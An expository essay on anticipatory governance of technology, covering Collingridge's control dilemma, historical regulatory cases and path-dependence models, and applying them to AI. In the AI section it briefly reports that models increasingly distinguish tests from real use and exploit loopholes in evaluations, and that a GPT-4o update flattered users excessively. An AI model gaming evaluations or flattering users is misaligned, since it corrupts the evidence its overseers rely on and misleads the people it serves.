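# Governing AI before its course is fixed: lock-in, irreversibility and the naming of futures to avoid

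## What anticipatory governance is and where the idea came from

Anticipatory governance is an approach in which a society builds the means to steer new technologies early, while they are still easy to change and nobody yet knows where they will lead. Social scientists in the United States developed the idea in the 2000s, mostly through work on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, later built a general framework on the idea and applied it to artificial intelligence.

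In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) defines *governance* as everything between two crude options, going ahead with a technology and banning it. This includes more than what governments do: licences, liability rules, treaties, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct, public education and protest all count. He also includes the laboratory, because researchers partly shape a technology there. An *emerging technology* is one whose main uses and effects have not yet settled, such as synthetic biology, quantum technologies and AI today. Its *trajectory* is the course that the technology and the institutions around it take over time. The car's trajectory, for instance, includes petrol stations, suburbs and traffic law as well as engines.

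In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston defines anticipatory governance as a broad capacity, spread through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". The final clause adds urgency because it implies that management may at some point become impossible, an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

### Anticipating, predicting and reacting

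The word "anticipatory" can be mistaken for "predictive", so Guston traces it to the Latin *ante* (beforehand) and *capere* (to take) and ties it to "capacity" rather than "forecast". Predicting means naming one future and being right or wrong about it, whereas anticipating means laying out several plausible futures, discussing them, and preparing to respond to more than one. For example, a hospital that drills for mass casualties anticipates a train crash without forecasting one. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) likewise write in *Steering AI's Future*, a report for the OECD, that foresight is meant to widen the range of developments policymakers consider, not to "get the future right".

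The distinction is real but not sharp, because anyone who picks four scenarios out of thousands has already judged some futures more worth attention than others. Staff at Guston's centre faced this problem when they tried to write scenarios that were both provocative and grounded. They found that nobody had worked out what "plausible" meant, and set up a separate project on the question.

Anticipatory governance also differs from reactive regulation, in which authorities wait for a harm to appear and then write a rule against it. Reactive regulators know what the harm is, but the evidence can arrive after the investment has been made. In *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston cite smart energy meters in the Netherlands, where officials understood the public's privacy worries too late and had to abort the rollout. David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the general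 problem in 1980, that a technology's effects are hard to know until the technology has become hard to change.

### From technology assessment to the nanotechnology laboratory

Anticipatory governance grew out of technology assessment, which took shape in the United States from the mid-1960s. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972 and soon had its own Office of Technology Assessment. At first, experts estimated a technology's likely effects and gave legislators a report that was supposed to be value-free. Critics argued that experts could not forecast the effects well, and that their choice of which effects to count reflected values other people might not share. Later versions included citizens and interest groups. In the 1980s, Dutch practitioners of "constructive" technology assessment moved assessment into the design process so that it could change the product.

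Guston and Daniel Sarewitz went further in 2002 with *real-time technology assessment*, which places social scientists alongside researchers while the research is under way. At Arizona State University, where Guston worked, staff analysed publication and patent databases to see where a field was heading, surveyed the public and scientists about their values, wrote scenarios for groups to discuss, and used interviews and observation to see whether any of this changed what scientists thought and did.

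The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 paid for much of the development of anticipatory governance. It set up a research programme on the societal aspects of nanotechnology, and required regular public input into decisions about research and the integration of societal concerns into technical work. The National Science Foundation then funded two university centres, including one at Arizona State, which received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010. In *Contradictory intent*, Fisher and Mahajan point to an unresolved tension in the Act between speed, which international competition seemed to demand, and proper regard for society's concerns.

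The practice slightly predates the term. Guston found hardly any use of "anticipatory governance" before 2001, though he sees the "anticipatory democracy" in Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* as a related idea. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) named the three parts still associated with it: foresight, engagement and integration.

In one of the Arizona centre's projects, a laboratory was developing a table-top device to scan small amounts of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. *Foresight* here meant a workshop at which the researchers and the centre's staff developed scenarios for such a device, and it led the scientists to change the focus of their research. *Engagement* means a two-way exchange with the public. The centre's largest attempt was a 2008 citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement, which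 brought lay people together in six places across the United States on the model of the Danish consensus conference. *Integration* means close work between social and natural scientists inside the laboratory. For this purpose, the centre coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Europe and East Asia.

The three depend on one another, which is why Guston insists on doing them together, as an "ensemble". Citizens need scenarios to deliberate on, and scientists and social scientists have to work side by side to write credible ones. Social scientists in the laboratory also need to know what the public values so they can bring it into the research.

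Guston, who took part in the programme, reports that scientists in the laboratory studies became more reflective and changed some of their practices, and that lay citizens reached discerning judgments. He also concedes reasonable worries about the forum's online component and about how much such events demand of participants. These results from laboratories and meeting rooms make it credible that early conversation can redirect a research group. The nanotechnology work offers little evidence on whether it can redirect an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars committed.

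In his 2014 article, Guston addresses three criticisms from the literature: that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern, that the public knew almost nothing about it, and that working closely with scientists made social scientists complicit in the scientists' hubris. He concludes that bringing previously excluded people into the conversation may not solve the problem of governing technology, but can help steer technology toward humane ends.

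The broader idea of *responsible innovation* grew out of this work and often appears beside it. Its best-known formulation is "care for the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". A framework that Jack Stilgoe and others published in 2013 makes anticipation one of four dimensions, alongside inclusion, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions and aims) and responsiveness (changing course as one learns). Responsible innovation differs mainly in reach, because anticipatory governance had relied on experiments with volunteers, mostly academic scientists. Stilgoe and Guston describe responsible innovation as an effort to connect the findings to the institutions that fund and run research. A British research council adopted a version of the framework, and the European Commission made responsible innovation a theme across its Horizon 2020 funding programme.

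### The OECD framework and its application to AI

By the 2020s the idea had spread from university centres to ministries. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) asks governments to shift from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development. The framework has five elements, and a year later Perset and colleagues matched each one to existing work on AI.

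| Element | What it asks of governments | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Agree on the values a technology should serve and carry them from agenda-setting through to design and regulation | The OECD AI Principles of 2019, updated in 2024, and a catalogue of tools for applying them |
| Strategic intelligence | Scan for early signs of change, assess technologies and explore possible futures | A monitor of AI incidents and an expert group on AI futures |
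| Stakeholder engagement | Involve the public and affected groups while they can still influence decisions | Public consultations and a network of over 400 experts |
| Agile regulation | Revise rules often, experiment under supervision, and use standards and codes alongside law | Regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under temporary rules), technical standards and guidance on business conduct |
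| International co-operation | Share evidence and develop common norms | The OECD's merger of efforts with the Global Partnership on AI in 2024 |

The OECD adds regulation and diplomacy to the Arizona version and reduces integration to a recommended action under the heading of engagement. This suits its audience, because a ministry can write a rule more easily than it can place an anthropologist in a company's laboratory.

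The AI report is most concrete about strategic intelligence. The incidents monitor uses machine learning to find and classify AI incidents in the international press. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the media probably makes the picture incomplete and unrepresentative, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and outside submissions. Even an improved monitor would mostly record harms that have already happened. The expert group on AI futures, at work since July 2023, looks further ahead. It identified 21 potential benefits, 38 potential risks and 66 policy approaches, and chose priorities among them. The priority risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and institutions that cannot keep up with the technology.

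The report maps initiatives, most of them the OECD's own, to illustrate the framework. It is a useful inventory but weak evidence that anticipatory governance changes what AI developers do. Perset and colleagues themselves describe many of the efforts as still nascent.

### Reducing risk and opening alternatives

People can want quite different things from "anticipatory governance". Bosso (2016) describes calls for "anticipatory risk governance" of nanotechnology before possibly irreversible harms appear. This approach takes the technology's arrival and purpose as given, and experts do most of the work of identifying hazards early. In the democratic approach, the public has as much standing as the engineers to discuss what the technology should be for.

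A risk assessor would ask how often the diagnostic device gives false alarms and whether its materials are safe. A citizens' panel might ask questions that the assessor's findings would not answer, such as whether people want to know about diseases before they have symptoms, who else would see the results, and whether the money would do more good in ordinary clinics.

The term "anticipatory governance" covers both because they need the same timing and many of the same tools, and because the same funders pay for them. Stilgoe and Guston attribute part of Europe's interest in responsible innovation to officials wanting to avoid another costly loss of public confidence, like the rejection of genetically modified crops. These officials can welcome a citizens' panel as an early warning of trouble, while its organisers see it as a way to give citizens a share in the decision.

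In practice, anticipatory governance tends to focus on risk. A famous precedent is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists drew up guidelines for their own work on recombinant DNA. They treated the matter as one of health and safety, and later scholars faulted them for leaving out questions of economic power. The focus on risk has persisted even among people who set out to avoid it. *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (2023), a review of 17 anticipatory exercises, found a strong tendency to explore a technology's impacts, especially the bad ones. Only five exercises explicitly questioned the technology's purposes, and those had methodological problems. The sample is small and the review is exploratory, but the imbalance is large. Aykut and colleagues also warn in an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies* that expert knowledge about the future can limit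 the possibilities people are willing to consider.

### The argument for acting early

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen Nobel laureates among them, published a four-sentence statement through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that it could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. The wider argument, of which this is one public version, has four premises:

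1. AI's trajectory is still open, and choices that people can make now would change it.
2. Some of the trajectories it could take cannot later be left, or only at a prohibitive cost.
3. Proof that AI is on such a trajectory may arrive only after the last good chance to leave it.
4. Some measures available now would, on present knowledge, do more good than harm.

If all four hold, some action is due now.

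Two of the statement's organisers express parts of this argument almost word for word. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto says that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined", which is the first premise. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, says that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which is the third. The statement omits the second premise, that some trajectories cannot later be left, and its signatories stress speed instead. Speed is a weaker reason to act early, because a society that can reverse a bad outcome suffers only the damage done in the meantime, and it may learn enough by waiting to justify that damage. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which seeks an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI, comes closer to the second premise when it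 warns of a closing window for meaningful intervention.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the fourth premise. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes his complaint that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He is glad that nobody steered the steam engine, and he blames those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Two examples do not establish a rule, but the objection is serious because the ignorance that delays proof also makes it hard to choose a good policy. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed the statement, replied that AI already has a direction. Developers are aiming at artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people), and he regards that aim as an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. His reply establishes that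 leaving developers alone is a choice with consequences, but not that governments would choose better.

The conclusion is also weaker than the title "We Must Act Now" suggests, because both a programme to measure AI's effects on jobs and a moratorium would count as "some action". Axios attributes the breadth of the signatories, from Paul Krugman to Tyler Cowen, to a text that the organisers kept tight and vague. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects that the statement demands immediate action from everyone without giving anyone a specific obligation. Specifying obligations means choosing particular measures, and the second premise can then be used against the reformers too, since a hastily created law or agency may prove as hard to remove as a technology.

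## The control dilemma: early ignorance and late powerlessness

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from two conditions. To prevent a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will cause them, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge thought societies seldom meet both conditions at the same time. His argument has three premises:

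1. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so.
2. By the time the harms are plain, changing the technology has become costly and slow.
3. There is no useful period in between, when people know enough and can still act cheaply.

Collingridge concluded that controlling a technology is difficult, "and not rarely impossible". The third premise is only implicit in his summary, but the conclusion needs it. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) rebuilt the argument as a formal dilemma and attacked this premise. He argued that many technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already beyond control, because predictions become reliable gradually.

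Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a non-renewable fuel. Decades later the problems were obvious, but too many other things depended on the car for people to change it easily.

Premise 1 depends on how much knowledge is enough to justify a decision. A government that demands proof of harm will nearly always find it is too early to act, even though it may have ample evidence to act on reasonable suspicion. Collingridge himself rejected the "justificationist" view that only a fully justified decision is rational.

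### The remedy that most accounts leave out

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies and decisions that people can easily correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm, which they can undo quickly and cheaply. He called the expense of applying a remedy the *control cost*.

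Suppose an electricity company expects demand to double. It can build one huge power station over ten years, or ten small ones that take two years each. If demand stays flat, a company building small stations notices after the first or second and stops. A company building the huge one has spent most of its money before it finds out. The huge station would have produced cheaper electricity if the forecast had been right, so the company that builds small ones gives up that possible saving in exchange for flexibility.

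Collingridge identified four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and system-built tower blocks. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners build extra capacity in case demand grows, and consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. This growth seems to prove the planners right, which makes their mistake hard to find.

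Croy's main objection is that nobody can know in advance what flexibility will be worth. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the damage it would do or the cost of monitoring it, so they had no way to decide how much to spend on being able to correct it. He adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so advice to "keep options open" helps only someone who can already tell which options will be worth having. He also argues that in a search for a cure for AIDS, it may be reasonable to give up flexibility for speed.

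Collingridge's partial answer was that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. Its lead time, unit size and capital cost can be estimated from the design. A planner can therefore rank two designs by how easily people could correct them, but still cannot tell how much extra to pay for the better one, so Croy's objection stands on that point. Croy makes a more modest proposal, that when little is known, planners should develop several alternatives and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

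*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work. Genus and Stirling read him as asking people to judge a technology by qualities they can examine today, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, instead of by its predicted consequences. They also stress accountability. Collingridge wanted decisions to come from bargaining between groups that share power, each with a veto, because experts and large organisations defend the technologies they are committed to.

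Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge. He never explained how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how such people could gain influence over those with more power. His preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, urgent ones, although many small steps can add up. A company that profits from an entrenched technology would also have a veto, and could use it to block the correction.

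### Late control: CFCs and leaded petrol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fit the first premise well. Manufacturers had used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans for decades, partly because they seemed safe. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit production, and later agreed to phase CFCs out.

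So late control was possible, and it prevented a great deal of harm. CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, reproduced a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. But the delay still did lasting damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. In its 2022 scientific assessment, the United Nations expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

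Leaded petrol is a worse case, and it does not fit the first premise at all. American companies began selling petrol with a lead additive in 1923, when doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and workers making the additive died of it the following year. The authorities had a warning while the product was new, and let sales continue. Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", after Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

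In 1908 nobody could have predicted leaded petrol, since engineers discovered only in 1921 that a lead additive stops engines from knocking. By 1923 the car was well established, but putting lead in its fuel was new, and lead was already known to be poisonous. People keep facing new decisions like this about a mature technology, each with its own early stage, so the chance to act early arises more often than Collingridge's example suggests. The lead case also shows that people can miss that chance for reasons other than ignorance.

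In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016), a professor of environmental law, draws on forty years of regulation to make a related distinction between new technologies and new ways of causing harm. A new engine may burn fuel in a new way, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do. As he puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators have mostly coped with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. They have had far more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, as with CFCs, because scientists need time to establish what is happening and companies with products at stake join the debate.

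On premise 2, Parson finds that control of familiar pollutants usually lags and then catches up. Advocates of regulation tend to lose the first round or two, but it becomes easier to show that the pollution matters as it grows, and that the remedies are affordable as engineers improve them. He adds an important condition, that the environment must be able to withstand the delay without, for example, an ecosystem collapsing.

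Parson also counts civilian nuclear power as a success, though Collingridge considered it the clearest case of the dilemma. Apart from Chernobyl, reactor accidents have killed very few members of the public, and Parson credits redundant safety systems, a small number of competent operators and near-universal agreement that the risk needed strict control. This is good evidence that people can manage a danger they do not fully understand. But it answers only part of Collingridge's complaint, because a safe reactor can still be a slow, expensive commitment that is hard to reverse.

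### Early restraint: recombinant DNA and blinding lasers

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They knew very little about the danger. Some experts thought a modified organism might spread catastrophically, and others thought the idea far-fetched. At Asilomar in February 1975 the researchers agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the scientists it funded, and relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear.

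The moratorium is close to what Collingridge recommended. It delayed a few laboratories by a few months, and the scientists could lift it whenever they liked. Parson attributes its success to strong control at the research stage. Public agencies funded much of the work and could attach conditions, and the researchers formed a small, well-connected community that could debate the risks with some sophistication. He cautions that so little was known at the time that the decision to go ahead may have been either sound judgment or a lucky gamble.

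States banned blinding laser weapons early, when several countries had developed them but no army had come to rely on them. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering, adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for it. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than a hundred states have joined.

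Ignorance was hardly a problem here, because doctors could say exactly what a strong laser does to an eye. The negotiators also succeeded partly because they asked for little. The protocol forbids only laser weapons designed to blind, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. It does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of a legitimate military use.

AI lacks most of these advantages. Private companies do much of the leading research, so a public funder cannot simply attach conditions to it. They also compete, whereas Berg's colleagues could pause together without any of them losing much. The same model can write software for a hospital or a burglar, so it is difficult to prevent a harmful use by banning a device. Parson places AI among "weakly defined technologies", where one name covers so many activities that a rule applied to all of them will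 restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The laser protocol suggests that a narrow ban on a well-described use has a better chance than a broad one, though it would leave most of AI's trajectory unchanged.

### How often early warnings prove false

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected fourteen hazards, from asbestos to CFCs, in which authorities ignored early warnings or delayed acting on them. The agency gave a political reason for this, since the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly allocated and short-term, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and arrive later. Acting on thin evidence will sometimes prove unnecessary, and critics of precaution say this happens all the time. The report's editors asked industry representatives for examples of such unnecessary action and received none they thought suitable.

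For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such mistakes themselves. They counted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two tests:

- Authorities suspected a risk and took regulatory measures against it.
- Later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

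They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They checked each one against reviews by international scientific bodies, using national reviews if there were none, and journal articles as a last resort.

Four of the 88 cases passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. In another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Many of the others failed for different reasons. For example, the scare linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was false, but no regulator had restricted the vaccine.

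| Genuine false alarm | What the US authorities did |
|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Planted more maize in case the disease returned and destroyed much of the harvest |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats |
| Food irradiation, from the late 1960s | Withheld new approvals for about twenty years over fears for consumers' health |

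The swine flu programme did the most damage. It reached 40 million people before officials suspended it over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. By then they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and the disease was more common among people who had received the vaccine. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Collingridge would have favoured this option because it was easy to correct. But keeping a decision open in a fast emergency can mean acting too late, and officials thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill.

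Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms they reviewed came from four books and articles whose writers were looking for exaggerated scares. The cases were not a random sample of governments' precautionary rules, so finding four real false alarms among them does not show how often such rules are mistaken. The ignored warnings were not a random sample either, because the agency chose them as examples of failure to act.

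The definition also keeps the count of false alarms low. It excludes unsettled cases, even though some of the rules in those cases may prove needless, and heavy-handed rules against small but real risks. The review does show that the critics' published examples are mostly poor ones. It offers less evidence about restraining technologies, because only two of the four false alarms, saccharin and irradiation, involved holding a product back.

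### Whether AI tightens the dilemma

The "evidence dilemma" is the closest thing in current AI policy to Collingridge's argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as improving rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, but in the evidence dilemma mistaken early rules can become entrenched too and do lasting harm.

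How far the dilemma's premises hold for AI depends on the risk. Fraud is an old crime, and Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, though there are few systematic figures on how common it is. Lawmakers do not need new science to act on it. Much less is known about dangerous abilities that nobody has yet seen in use. Testing for them before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. For these risks, ignorance may last until well after millions of people have access to the system.

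AI is also spreading quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. If AI becomes entrenched as people adopt it, the period when changing course is easy will be short.

The most widely quoted measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a research organisation that tests the most capable general-purpose AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this "time horizon" at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It reports that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

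A correction in March 2026 cut METR's values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. For tasks that coding agents can do reliably, Bengio and colleagues put the horizon at about half an hour in early 2026, up from under ten minutes a year before. Growth is fast by either standard, but a time horizon measures ability at a certain kind of task, not harm or how much work people have handed over.

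Legislation moves more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, dates the start of the Commission's enforcement powers to 2 August 2026. That is more than five years after the proposal, long enough for the time horizon to double nearly ten times even at METR's slower rate. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models; lawmakers added them during the negotiations. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported that month.

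The comparison is a little unfair to legislators. They can amend a bill while it is pending, as these legislators did, and a law against fraud does not become outdated when fraudsters get better tools. Laws that describe particular systems or set technical thresholds are the most likely to become outdated as AI changes. Other forms of control can also take effect much faster than a statute. For example, the pause on recombinant DNA research required only a letter and the cooperation of the scientists who read it.

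There is a good case that AI loosens the dilemma instead. Most people use leading models over the internet, on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for faults, change the model for every user at once, or bring back the previous version. Compared with mistakes in a car or a power station, mistakes in these models come close to Collingridge's ideal of being quick to find and cheap to fix. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. On this view governments can wait for evidence, because the product will still be easy to correct once they have it.

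The argument is strong for faults that show up quickly in a model the developer hosts. It is much weaker once users have downloaded the model, because nobody can recall their copies. BISI reports that 23 per cent of the best-performing AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that more than three-fifths of those are fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of 375 such tools have any safeguards. A patch also cannot fix a fault that testers have missed, or undo what someone has already done with the model's help.

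Users can resist a withdrawal too. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, paying customers protested, and OpenAI restored their access within days. A company that had rebuilt its accounts department around a model would have a far stronger reason to object than customers who liked a chatbot. Developers have also announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to Bengio and colleagues. A developer can replace a model quickly, but its investors will still want a return on the data centres. These are large, expensive and dependent on specialised chips and power supplies, so they show at least three of Collingridge's four warning signs.

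## Path dependence and technological lock-in

Collingridge's warning signs help a planner spot a technology that will be hard to correct, but they do not explain how a society comes to depend on one technology instead of another, or why people stay with one that few would choose if starting again. Economists took up these questions in the 1980s, and their answers rely on four terms that are easy to confuse.

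An outcome shows *path dependence* if it depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. A technology has *increasing returns* to adoption if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge. A railway gains more from a given width of track when more of the lines it connects to use the same width. *Entrenchment* is the build-up of skills, buildings, suppliers and laws that depend on a technology and make it more expensive to change. *Technological lock-in* occurs when leaving an established technology costs more than users or governments will pay, even if a better one exists.

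Mere persistence differs from all of these. A stone bridge may stand for centuries because stone is durable, and cooks go on using knives because nothing cuts better. A historian who claims path dependence has to argue that a different order of early events would have produced a different outcome, and one who claims lock-in has to identify the costs that keep people from switching. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* criticizes scholars for often using the term to mean only that "history matters", which is true of nearly everything.

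Lock-in can also occur without increasing returns. A factory owner who has already paid for her machines will keep them as long as running them costs less than buying and running new ones.

### Arthur's adoption model

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, built the standard model of lock-in. He set out the first version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), but economists usually cite the later one, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

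Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice, considering only what the two technologies offer that day. Half of them prefer A by 2 units of benefit, and half prefer B by 2 units. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for the next person.

While the two are close, people follow their own preferences. If A pulls ahead, a newcomer who prefers B will still choose A once

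0.1 × (A's adopters − B's adopters) > 2,

which means a lead of more than 20. At exactly 20 this newcomer is indifferent, and the arithmetic is simplest if indifferent people follow the crowd. From then on everyone chooses A, its lead grows with each choice, and B never recovers.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses the contest between two technologies, A and B, using the mathematics of a gambler betting on coin tosses. The gap between them rises or falls by one with each new adopter until one leads by 20 and wins. Starting from a tie, this takes 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions on average. If A leads by 10, it is 10 steps from winning and 30 from losing, so its chance of winning is 30 in 40, or 75 per cent. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

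A small, steady push early on has a large effect. If an advertising campaign raised the share of newcomers who naturally prefer A from 50 to 55 per cent, A would win from a tie about 98 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, accidents are likely to decide the result only when preferences are split almost evenly between the two technologies.

Subsidizing B late costs far more than subsidizing it early. When A leads by 100 adopters, its extra adopters are worth 10 units to a newcomer. Someone who prefers B by 2 units therefore needs a payment of 8 units to choose it, and someone who prefers A by 2 needs 12. Paying only the newcomers who prefer B would stop the gap from growing but not close it, because the other half would still choose A. If a government instead pays every newcomer just enough to choose B, and stops when B leads by 20, the subsidy costs about 10 units on average when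 it starts from a tie and about 525 when it starts from A's lead of 100.

So in this model, a rich and determined government could still reverse lock-in by spending enough, which it could not do after a true point of no return. Arthur warns that subsidies are a poor way to keep two such technologies in balance, because small ones do nothing and large ones drive out the leader. He also considers an island where everyone has come to drive on the same side of the road. Paying individual drivers to switch sides would be useless and dangerous. Sweden did change sides in 1967, by ordering everyone to switch on the same morning.

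If a government clearly favours one outcome, Arthur advises it to steer the process towards it at the start. But that is when the government knows least about the technologies, so the control dilemma applies here too. Arthur admits that the eventual returns may be hard to judge, and in 1983 he gave the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example.

The model also simplifies by assuming that nobody owns either technology, that nobody can wait for it to improve, and that the benefits of adoption never level off. Arthur notes that if they do level off, the two technologies can share the market. But expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people may adopt a standard simply because they expect others to.

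### QWERTY and the three degrees of path dependence

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists still disagree about what it proves. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were designing typewriters that avoided the jamming. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

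David's explanation is touch typing, which teachers developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. He identifies three conditions that together produced lock-in:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter was useful to a business only if typists knew its layout.
- **Economies of scale.** The more people used QWERTY, the cheaper it became for everyone to use.
- **Near-irreversible investment.** Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, but typists could not cheaply relearn them.

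David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard layout had repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in 1990. They pointed out that Dvorak was a naval officer at the time, and that a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

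*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three claims that the literature tends to treat as one, and illustrates them with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax.

| Degree | The claim | What it would mean for VHS |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects, but people missed nothing better | The formats were equally good and the choice between them was arbitrary |
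| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known | Betamax proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | People could have known of a better path and taken it, but did not | Buyers could have learned that Betamax was better but failed to coordinate |

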